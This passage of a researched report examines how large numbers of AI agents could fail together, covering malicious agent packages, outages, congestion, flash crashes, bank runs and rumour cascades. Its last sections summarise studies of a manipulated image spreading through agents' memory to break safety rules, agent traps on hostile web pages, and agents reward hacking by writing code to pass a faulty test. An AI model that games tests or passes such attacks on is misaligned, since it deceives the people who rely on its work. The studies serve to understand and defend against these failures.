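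By June ClawHub was showing results from three scanners. Xiong and Zhang compared them with the judgments of two human reviewers on 180 skills, weighted to represent a pool of 276. The reviewers flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, which is a broader standard than malware. The best scanner caught 61 per cent of the flagged skills, and the others caught 22 and 25 per cent. If the scanners' misses were independent, all three would have missed about 23 per cent of the flagged skills. The published rates imply that all three missed about 35 per cent. The sample is small and covers a tiny part of the registry, but the result fits the earlier example of payment checkers with a shared blind spot.

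### Three bad packages

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, but Postmark had not made it. Postmark says an impostor published 15 harmless versions on npm, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied emails to an outside server. The agent had no obvious sign of trouble because each email still reached the intended recipient.

Koi, which discovered the backdoor in postmark-mcp, described the package as part of developers' daily work. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, so developers had only two days to come to trust it. OSV, a public database of software threats, listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared, in *Malicious code in postmark-mcp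 (npm)* (2025).

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth were in active use and guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which would include the harmless versions. Neither figure measures how many emails the attacker received. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed could keep forwarding their users' email.

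The incident involving Cline, an AI coding agent, was milder. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised publishing token, which works like a password, to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only known addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the release was available for eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

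Cline reported that the release delivered no malicious code. Users got a powerful program they hadn't asked for, but there is no confirmed theft. The attacker could presumably have installed malware just as easily. The incident did not affect Cline's VS Code extension, which has 11 million users.

The bad release, version 2.3.0, was easy to distinguish from a genuine one. StepSecurity, a software security company, found that somebody had published it by hand, whereas Cline's usual releases came from an automated system and had a signed record of their origin. An installer that required this record would have rejected the bad release.

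The LiteLLM attack was potentially much worse. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call AI models from many companies in the same way. Developers often use it to avoid depending on one model, but agents that use different models can then all depend on LiteLLM.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of how attackers compromised LiteLLM. The system that prepared LiteLLM's releases ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the compromised version ran in an environment that also held LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attackers took those credentials and uploaded two malicious releases to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

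According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the releases searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. Willison (2026) lists many other targets, including command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Some people could have received the bad releases without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other tools install it as a dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed dependency versions, were not affected.

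ypyl (2026), in *Malicious Code Found in LiteLLM PyPI Release 1.82.8*, puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at nearly 97 million downloads a month. At that rate, people and automated systems would download it about 90,000 times in 40 minutes. That isn't an estimate of victims, since some of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions and one organisation can account for thousands. Nor does LiteLLM's account give a number of victims. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), from the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, states that none of FutureSearch's own users were affected.

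The attack was discovered quickly partly by luck. According to ypyl, a developer noticed it only because the installation ran into a memory fault. A more carefully written version might have gone undetected for as long as postmark-mcp did.

| Incident | Time until somebody exposed or stopped it | Known reach | What the software took or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc skills | Probably days or weeks | No reliable figure | Passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets |
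| postmark-mcp | About 9 days | 1,643 downloads, including harmless versions | Copies of emails |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Installed OpenClaw without asking |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No published count; perhaps tens of thousands of downloads | Passwords and access keys |

None of these cases has a confirmed count of people who lost money or data. Theft is hard to count because victims may not notice it or may not know which program was responsible.

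### When a service stops

A service outage can cause failures without anyone installing anything. Cloudflare runs servers between many websites and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, described a failure of those servers in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, which Cloudflare then distributed across its network. The file exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, and the software failed.

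Websites began returning errors at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was back to normal by 14:30, and all systems by 17:06. People had trouble reaching ChatGPT, among other services. Such an outage could cut a personal agent off from both its model and the pages it needs to read, even if the model's provider and the websites have nothing else in common.

In both the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike failures, the company rapidly distributed a data file that exposed an untested assumption in its software. Recovery took days for CrowdStrike but hours for Cloudflare, because Cloudflare could replace the file on its own servers.

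A service can also disappear without a technical fault. For example, a government could order a provider to withdraw a model, and more thorough testing would not prevent that. For agents that depended on the model, the effect would resemble a long outage with a single cause.

Such an order would disrupt an agent less if its model were easy to replace. An OpenClaw owner could switch to an older model or one from another company, perhaps within minutes, but scheduled tasks might fail until the owner noticed. Muse users can't choose another model, so if a government ordered Meta to withdraw Muse Spark, they would have to wait for Meta to supply a replacement.

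Switching models automatically would keep an agent running, but the replacement might have weaknesses the original lacked. Zhan and colleagues' fake papers, for example, trapped some models far more often than others. An owner would notice if the agent stopped working, but might not notice if it silently switched to a more vulnerable model and its work was compromised as a result.

### How fast the trigger spreads

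A defect in widely used software need not make every copy fail together. Suppose most websites ran the same program, and a flaw in it let an attacker take over sites by sending each one a malicious request. The flaw could affect agents even if none of them ran the program, because an attacker who took over a popular website could change what every agent read there.

But the attacker would have to send the request to each vulnerable server. Software could do much of that work, but every hour would give more owners time to install a fix. CrowdStrike's customers had no such time, because the company's update system delivered the trigger to their machines.

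Owners who couldn't install the fix at once could also close their sites for a while. Giving up some availability to protect integrity is often sensible, since a site can reopen more easily than it can recover stolen data.

Slow updates therefore protect users from malicious new releases but leave existing flaws in place longer. Pinned dependencies kept the malicious LiteLLM releases away from users of the official Docker image, but a website owner who had pinned the flawed program would keep the flaw until somebody changed the version.

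## Sound decisions that collide: congestion and flash crashes

In the fourth version of the Bank X story, the notice is true, but a million sensible withdrawals may still bring down the bank. This kind of congestion is easiest to see in traffic.

### A thousand drivers and two roads

Every morning a thousand drivers take one of two roads to the same town. The first road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it, and the second takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. If 750 drivers take the first and 250 take the second, both roads take 25 minutes, and nobody could save time by switching.

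Suppose every driver has an agent that recommends whichever of two roads was faster the day before. On Sunday, a holiday, both roads are empty, and the first takes 10 minutes and the second 20. On Monday all the agents recommend the first road, which then takes 30 minutes, while the empty second road would have taken 20. On Tuesday everyone switches to the second road, and the trip takes 40 minutes. On Wednesday they all switch back. While this continues, the average trip takes 35 minutes.

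Each recommendation would have been right for a single driver if the other 999 had stayed where they were. A planner who could assign drivers to roads would put 625 on the first and 375 on the second, for an average trip of 24.4 minutes. Letting drivers choose for themselves adds less than 40 seconds each, so selfishness is a much smaller problem than moving together, which adds ten minutes.

The agents could avoid this without communicating. If each one chose the first road with probability 0.75, about 750 drivers would typically take it, give or take 14, and the two travel times would usually differ by around half a minute. But the agents would have to make their random choices independently, and some would have to send their users down the road that looked slower.

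Physicists study a simplified version of this problem called the minority game, which Challet and Zhang introduced in 1997. An odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player has a few rules for predicting the next round from the results of recent rounds. When there are many players and few distinct rules, large groups follow the same rule, and the number of players on each side swings more widely than if everyone tossed a coin. With somewhat more variety in the rules, the swings become smaller than coin tossing would produce. A million agents running on a handful of models look more like the case with many players and few rules.

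Real navigation apps do better than the agents in the example. Drivers set out at different times, and the apps update their estimates during the journey, so later drivers see the queue that earlier ones caused. A company whose app guides many of the cars could also split them between roads. Nobody does that for people who use different apps, or agents that each serve one person.

Navigation apps have also caused trouble for people who don't use them. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through the town on their way to the George Washington Bridge. The detour presumably saved those commuters time. During the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps because some apps were directing them to empty streets near the fire. That was closer to a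 common-mode failure, since even a single driver would have been wrong to go there.

Personal agents will probably run into congestion first in small matters. If an airline cancels a flight, 300 passengers' agents might all try within a second to book the 20 free seats on the next flight. The other 280 would have to try something else, which is annoying but no worse than a queue at the desk. The damage is greater when those who miss out can't try again, or when their attempts destroy the thing they all want.

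### When each action changes the signal

Traffic corrects itself to some extent, because each extra car makes a road less attractive to the next driver. But if drivers all react to the same outdated information, too many of them can switch roads at once. In a falling market or a bank run, by contrast, each person who leaves gives the next one a better reason to leave.

Take a share that costs $100, and 1,000 agents that each own some of it. Every user has told their agent to sell if the price falls to a certain limit, which is a common precaution. The limits are evenly spread between $90 and $100, so each $1 fall triggers 100 sales. If each sale lowers the price by half a cent, 100 sales lower it by another $0.50, which triggers 50 more sales, and so on. Let k be the further fall that each $1 fall causes, in this case 0.5. The total is then

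total fall = first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall / (1 − k)

A $1 fall grows to $2 and stops there. If each sale instead lowers the price by a full cent, k is 1, and every $1 fall causes another $1 fall. The price then keeps falling until it reaches $90 and all 1,000 agents have sold.

The agents follow the same instructions in both cases, but the number of buyers differs, and a sale moves the price further when few people want to buy. No user can see k, and it can change within minutes.

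### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by about 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. No false report set off the fall, unlike the brief one that followed the hacked Associated Press tweet three years later. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings in September 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

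Prices had already been falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The sale was worth about $4.1 billion and was meant to protect the company against a further fall in the shares it owned. The company used a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had also taken price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

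Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then began selling at 2:41. The price fell by 3 per cent in four minutes. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

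The fund company's program sold faster as volume rose, as if this volume meant that the market could absorb more. Nine per cent of 27,000 contracts is 2,430, about twelve times the number these traders had actually taken off the market. The program's own sales had also helped to raise the volume.

By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

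The trouble in individual shares was only starting. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for problems. Some firms then returned with less generous offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some shares had no genuine buyers left, so sell orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Even so, over 98 per cent of shares changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

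The market makers' part in the crash was congestion. A single firm that stops trading when its data look strange does no harm and may avoid a large loss, as the regulators recognised, but many firms doing so together left the market without buyers. The fund company's program is harder to classify. Selling $4.1 billion without regard to price looks like a mistake even if everyone else behaves normally, although it might have done no harm on a calmer day.

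Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined whether high-frequency traders were to blame. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including which account made it. In their 2014 revision, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

High-frequency traders contributed to the fall by doing what they ordinarily did. On the three days before 6 May, they made 34 per cent of all aggressive sales, in which the seller accepts a waiting buyer's price, but 55 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts traded before a price drop. They were good at spotting when the buyers at the current price were about to run out, and they sold to those buyers before slower traders could. This only speeds up small price changes on a calm day, but on 6 May prices were already falling and it pushed them down further.

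In the final version, published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. They also found that the high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell. Someone who had tested any of these trading programs on an ordinary day would therefore have seen roughly the behaviour that made the crash worse, and would probably have approved it.

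The comparison with personal agents has limits, because these were professional traders using programs that followed simple rules in a market where a fraction of a second matters. The closest parallel is the market makers' pause, since developers want an agent to be cautious when it sees something strange. If a million agents responded to an odd price by refusing to buy, each would be protecting its user, but anyone who needed to sell that day would struggle to find a buyer.

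### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it truthfully announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals came to roughly four fifths of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022, which were about $173 billion.

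Bank X shows why withdrawing could be sensible for each of them. Suppose its only deposits are the million accounts of $5,000, or $5 billion in total. It has $1 billion in cash, and loans worth $4.2 billion if it waits for borrowers to repay but only $3.2 billion if it has to sell them quickly. The bank owns more than it owes, so depositors are safe if they all stay. If they all withdraw, its cash and the sale of its loans raise only $4.2 billion, which is enough to repay the first 840,000 depositors in full. The other 160,000 get nothing unless somebody else provides the money.

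The tipping point lies between those extremes. Once its cash is gone, the bank must give up about $1.31 of good loans for every dollar it pays out. It can cover withdrawals by about 328,000 people, or $1.64 billion, and still repay the remaining depositors in full. An agent that expects fewer people to leave should tell its user to stay, and one that expects more should withdraw the money. Either prediction comes true if enough agents make it. If the agents read the notice at 550 a second, as in the original example, and all decide to leave, the bank passes the tipping point in about ten minutes.

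The real run on Silicon Valley Bank complicates the comparison because it was partly a cascade. Many of the bank's customers knew each other or had the same investors, and some of those investors advised them to leave, so belief spread from person to person as well as through the announcement.

The other complication, deposit insurance, makes Bank X look safer. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000 at each bank. More than 90 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit, but the $5,000 accounts at Bank X would be well below it. A good agent should know this and tell its user not to worry, so better models may well prevent a run. But an agent could still reason that moving the money costs nothing and avoids the risk of losing access to it for a few days. If a million agents reasoned this way, they would bring down the bank even though hardly any of their users'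 money was at risk.

The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank on 12 March, including the uninsured ones, so the customers who had stayed lost nothing either, but they could not have counted on that three days earlier. A correction can stop a run that starts with a false notice if it comes in time, but Silicon Valley Bank had no false notice to correct.

### Can models stay out of each other's way?

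Agents can avoid some congestion by making different choices from one another when that benefits them. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The study asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group was offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The people could win a dollar, while the models received no money, only a prompt promising a reward.

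The researchers put each question to each model 50 times in each of the three conditions, and counted how often two independent answers agreed.

| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models adjusted in the right direction each time, so they weren't just repeating a default answer. They were much better than people at choosing the same answer when asked to match, but much worse at choosing different ones. Part of the gap between models and people without incentives may come from the instructions, because the prompt for simply naming something did not ask the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that request, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 per cent for the 14 models still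 available, which is still three times the human rate.

If two agents chosen at random agree 27 per cent of the time, at least 27 per cent of all agents must give the most popular answer. This is because the agreement rate is the sum of the squares of each answer's share, which can't be larger than the largest share. Suppose a million agents on one model each try to book a restaurant that the others will avoid. At an agreement rate of 27 per cent, at least 270,000 of them will choose the same restaurant. At the human rate of 4 per cent, the most popular restaurant would attract between 40,000 and 200,000.

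The models' written reasoning shows that they usually understood the task. When they had to differ, most wrote that they should pick something obscure. But two copies that look for an obscure city by the same reasoning can easily pick the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points.

Telling the models how to randomise helped much more. Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random. Agreement fell to 12 per cent between copies of the same model and to 3 per cent between different models. The models could therefore have done better in the original task, but mostly didn't find a good enough method. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also lowered agreement, but people still did better.

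Personal agents have a source of variety because each one knows different things about its user. To imitate this, the researchers gave the models personas based on the ages, occupations and other characteristics of the people in the study. The models' answers became more like the people's, but the models still did much worse than people when they had to give different answers from one another. A real agent's memory holds far more than a short persona, so the experiment may understate how much personal details would make agents' choices differ.

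There are other reasons not to apply the percentages directly to personal agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. When they had to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 per cent of the time and two copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93 per cent. Naming a city also has no real consequences, and the models could not learn from earlier rounds the way commuters do. Still, the drivers in the road example need the skill that the models lacked, and they have only two options instead of every city in the world.

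### Congestion on purpose

Somebody could also cause congestion deliberately. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts the ways a hostile web page can exploit AI agents into six types. Most attack one agent at a time, for example through its reasoning or memory. One type, systemic traps, instead exploits the way agents respond to each other and to the same signals. An attacker might publish something that sends many agents after the same limited resource, or starts a chain in which each agent's reaction provokes the next.

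A systemic trap can work without a lie or a hidden instruction. An attacker who wants to take a small shop's website offline could find a genuine offer there, such as ten televisions at half price, and publicise it where agents look for bargains, so that their visits overload the site. Each agent would be doing its job. Prompt-injection filters would detect nothing, and a fact-checker would confirm the offer.

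Franklin and colleagues describe systemic traps as more theoretical than their other categories. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory demonstration with a few agents doesn't show that anyone could steer a million agents belonging to different people. An attacker would also have to predict how the agents would respond as a group, which is harder than fooling one agent, though shared models make the prediction easier.

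### What financial authorities conclude

Financial regulators have thought about this problem longer than most, because their job includes preventing harm that no single firm intends. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2023 that AI could make markets more fragile if many traders received the same signal from one underlying model or data supplier. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, listed correlated market behaviour among the main ways AI could threaten stability. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in April 2025.

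The fullest assessment is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), by the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The paper describes five sources of such risk, including banks that owe money on demand but have lent it out on long terms, and firms that all own the same assets. The advisers judge that widespread use of similar AI models makes four of the five worse. They add that traditional stress tests, which trace what banks owe each other, are poor at capturing failures that start in a shared model or data source.

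These are expert judgements, and the advisers say they do not rank how severe each risk is. They also accept that sameness in finance is old. Bankers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk software. Flash crashes have done limited damage so far, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. The advisers worry that AI could bring the same speed to parts of the financial system that still react slowly. A depositor, for example, still has to notice the news and log in.

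Cecchetti and colleagues say, with qualifications, that regulators already have the tools they need. They suggest adjusting existing rules, such as how much cash banks must hold, and giving supervisors more expertise. But they note that companies that supply AI are mostly outside the reach of financial regulators. That gap matters more for personal agents than for trading firms, because a regulator can order a bank to hold more cash against a run but has little say over how Muse or Dots decides when to withdraw users' deposits.

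Some evidence suggests, however, that AI traders may herd less than people do, which might mean fewer bubbles. Researchers gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding, in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can also see what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own hints, and did so more than financial professionals who had taken the same test. But prompts telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd in situations where following others was the rational choice.

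This is reassuring about one cause of joint behaviour, herding, in which traders set aside what they know and copy others. The test can detect herding because each participant receives a different hint. But depositors' agents that all read the same notice about Bank X have the same hint. They could ignore one another, rely on their own reading of the evidence and still all withdraw within the same half hour. The simulated market of Ross and colleagues fits this explanation because its AI traders improved prices until they all received the same misleading commentary.

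## Agents that copy one another: rumour cascades and spread

Agents with different hints can still fail together if they watch one another, as in the last Bank X story, where the news passes from agent to agent.

Most personal agents cannot message one another directly. But they can read what other agents write, such as reviews and posts on Moltbook, and often see what others have chosen, for example from a shop's bestseller list.

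### How two early choices can decide for everyone

Economists have explained how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described the informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people who have seen others' choices do best to follow those choices and ignore their own information. Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

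Suppose a new removal company is equally likely to be good or bad, and agents decide one after another whether to hire it. Each agent has one private clue, such as a neighbour's opinion, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each agent can also see whether earlier agents hired the company, but not their clues.

1. The first agent has nothing else to go on, so it follows its clue.
2. The second agent can work out the first one's clue from its choice. If its own clue agrees, it does the same. If not, the two clues cancel out and it tosses a coin.
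3. If the first two agents both hired the company, the third hires it too, whatever its own clue. The first agent's clue was certainly favourable and the second's probably was, which outweighs one unfavourable clue.
4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third, which would have hired the company anyway. It is in the same position as the third and does the same, and so does everyone after it.

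If the first two agents make different choices, their clues cancel out and the third agent decides as if it were the first. Two early refusals start a cascade of refusals, just as two early acceptances start a cascade of acceptances.

Suppose the company is in fact good. Both of the first two agents hire it with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, where 0.3/2 is the chance that the second agent has a misleading clue but its coin toss favours the company. Both refuse with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. In the other 21 per cent of cases they split, and the next pair starts again. The crowd therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. For clues that are right with probability p, the general formula is

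probability of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A cascade is almost certain to start eventually. The chance that ten agents choose without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about one in 2,400.

If 101 agents could see one another's clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about once in 75,000 cases. Agents that copy one another lose nearly all of that information, so they do only slightly better than if they all relied on one shared source that is right 70 per cent of the time.

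| What each agent goes by | Average share of agents that are wrong | Chance that nearly all are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own clue | 30% | Practically none |
| One source that they all read | 30% | 30% |
| Its own clue and earlier agents' choices | About 25% | About 25% |
| Everybody's clues | Almost none | Practically none |

A public source can make agents that copy one another wrong more often. Suppose all the agents first read a review that is right 71 per cent of the time. No single clue is strong enough to outweigh the review, so every agent follows it, and they are all wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes how slightly better public information makes people ignore their own information sooner.

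They also explain when cascades don't form. A choice between hiring and not hiring reveals little about an agent's clue, but if agents chose from a continuous range, such as how much to pay, small differences in their choices would usually reveal their clues to later agents. In Banerjee's model, people still copy even though the choices are continuous, because only the exactly right choice pays anything.

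AI agents could in principle avoid the problem by publishing their evidence along with their choices. They may also be less prone to it than people, since the models in the herding test described earlier mostly relied on their own hints.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade can look like overwhelming evidence even when it is based on very little information. After the first two agents hire the removal company, the probability that it is good is about 75 per cent, and it stays there after a million have hired it because the later choices add no information.

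Suppose a consumer group then publishes an unfavourable report that is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one agent's clue. The probability falls to about 57 per cent. The next agent with an unfavourable clue of its own will refuse, which ends the cascade. A report that was right 95 per cent of the time would reverse the crowd's choice immediately.

Even a suspicion that things have changed can be enough to reverse a cascade. In an example from the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5 per cent chance that the right choice has switched after the first hundred people have chosen. The chance that the crowd then reverses its behaviour is more than 9 per cent, nearly twice as high.

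If agents reasoned this way, a believable statement from Bank X's regulator would probably end the rumour. But the theory assumes that everybody understands how little the crowd knows.

### When a rumour comes back as confirmation

Suppose an agent reads an unverified post saying that Bank X has frozen withdrawals. It writes a summary, which its user publishes on a blog. A second agent searches for the bank, finds both the post and the blog, and reports that two sources agree. Someone publishes that report too. When the first agent checks the story the next day, it finds the second agent's report and takes it as confirmation, although the report is based partly on the first agent's own summary.

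The original word "unverified" could easily disappear as agents repeat the claim. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, an opinion article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that text loses context and doubt each time one AI model passes it to another, while the result looks like independent validation. Marwala gives no measurements, but the effect of double-counting is easy to calculate.

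Suppose the claim about Bank X starts out as likely to be true as false, and the post comes from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent that reads the post should be 70 per cent sure of the claim, and reading ten copies should not change that. If it mistook three copies for independent reports, it would be 93 per cent sure, and with ten copies it would be 99.98 per cent sure. Suppose the regulator, whose denials are right 95 per cent of the time, then denied the claim. An agent that had counted the post once would lower its estimate to 11 per cent, while one that had counted it ten times would still be more than 99 per cent sure.

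*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs in groups of language-model agents were harder to remove once established than to prevent. The paper links adoption to how well a claim fits with what an agent already believes, so double-counting may not be the main reason they persist. Either way, it would be risky to assume that agents' cascades are as fragile as the theory predicts.

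### The threshold at one

Epidemiologists measure spread by R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If each agent that believes Bank X is failing convinces an average of R others, and R is below 1, then a rumour that starts with one agent will convince an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents, counting the first. This is the same sum as for the falling share price.

An R of 0.5 gives a total of 2 agents, and an R of 0.9 gives 10. If R is above 1, the rumour can keep growing until few agents are left to convince. With an R of 2, it could reach a million agents in about 20 rounds. If each round takes 30 minutes, that is ten hours, compared with half an hour when all the agents read the notice themselves, so anyone trying to correct a cascade may have much more time.

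R depends on how many other agents each affected agent meets and how easily it convinces them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that an idea passed on with probability p in each meeting tends to grow exponentially once affected agents each meet more than 1/p others. For an idea that convinces one listener in 20, that means meeting more than 20 others.

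The threshold also makes partial protection more valuable. If R is 2 and slightly more than half of all agents ignore the rumour, R falls below 1 and the rumour dies out, which protects the other agents too. If all the agents read the same false notice, protecting half of them does not prevent the other half from failing.

A real agent's chance of being convinced may vary from one meeting to the next. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, the chance of adopting a belief followed an S-shaped curve, which is typical of ideas that people accept only after hearing them from several others. Beliefs also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are connected to one another and can reinforce the message. A rumour that couldn't spread from a single agent might therefore spread if several agents repeated it to the same group.

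The best-known evidence about rumours among people comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They followed about 126,000 rumours on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and found that false ones spread further, faster and to more people than true ones. The top 1 per cent of false rumours reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so it doesn't show that false news in general spreads further or faster than true news.

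The false rumours also travelled through longer chains of people. Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared when they compared true and false rumours that had reached the same number of people. The simplest explanation is that false rumours spread by the same process as true ones but are somewhat more infectious. Near the threshold, a small difference in infectiousness has a large effect. For example, raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average total from 10 people to 20.

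### Experiments with agents

In *Agent Smith* (2024), an early experiment now mostly of historical interest, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million AI agents that could read images. They put one manipulated image in one agent's memory. The image spread as the agents talked in pairs, and it made them break their safety rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in such attacks the memory system copies the harmful material automatically, so the agents don't need to be persuaded to pass it on.

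Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas that agents pass on only if persuaded. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation afterwards, but kept their files. An agent passed an idea on in 55 per cent of meetings if the idea had reached the file that holds its basic instructions, and in 17 per cent if it was only in another file. By the rule of thumb, an agent with the idea in its instructions would need to meet only about two others for the idea to keep spreading.

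However, the ideas were easy to stop. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas that would get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to delete the idea. Agents with a task to do were less likely to pass an idea on, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, where their usual method failed to produce an idea that spread well. Other posts there diluted the message, and agents were more suspicious. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

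Many ideas also changed as they spread. One began as a message to agents that they depended on American technology, and after several meetings it was about their dependence on a particular type of processor and operating system.

These results are encouraging, but most of the experiments used two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and susceptibility varied widely among the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. The researchers also point out that on a site like Moltbook, where any agent can read any post, an attacker might do better to flood the site with posts than to rely on agents passing a message along.

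A bad habit may be harder to stop than a strange idea. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents could report the problem or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

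In the largest experiment, Vaid put one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but on another, no agent copied the cheat.

A common cause could partly explain the gap between 44 and 2 per cent, because neighbours used the same model and faced the same faulty test. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Vaid's other experiments are better evidence of copying because they changed only what an agent could see. When the record of teammates' work contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44 to 96 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test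 in all 84 trials that included an accepted cheat.

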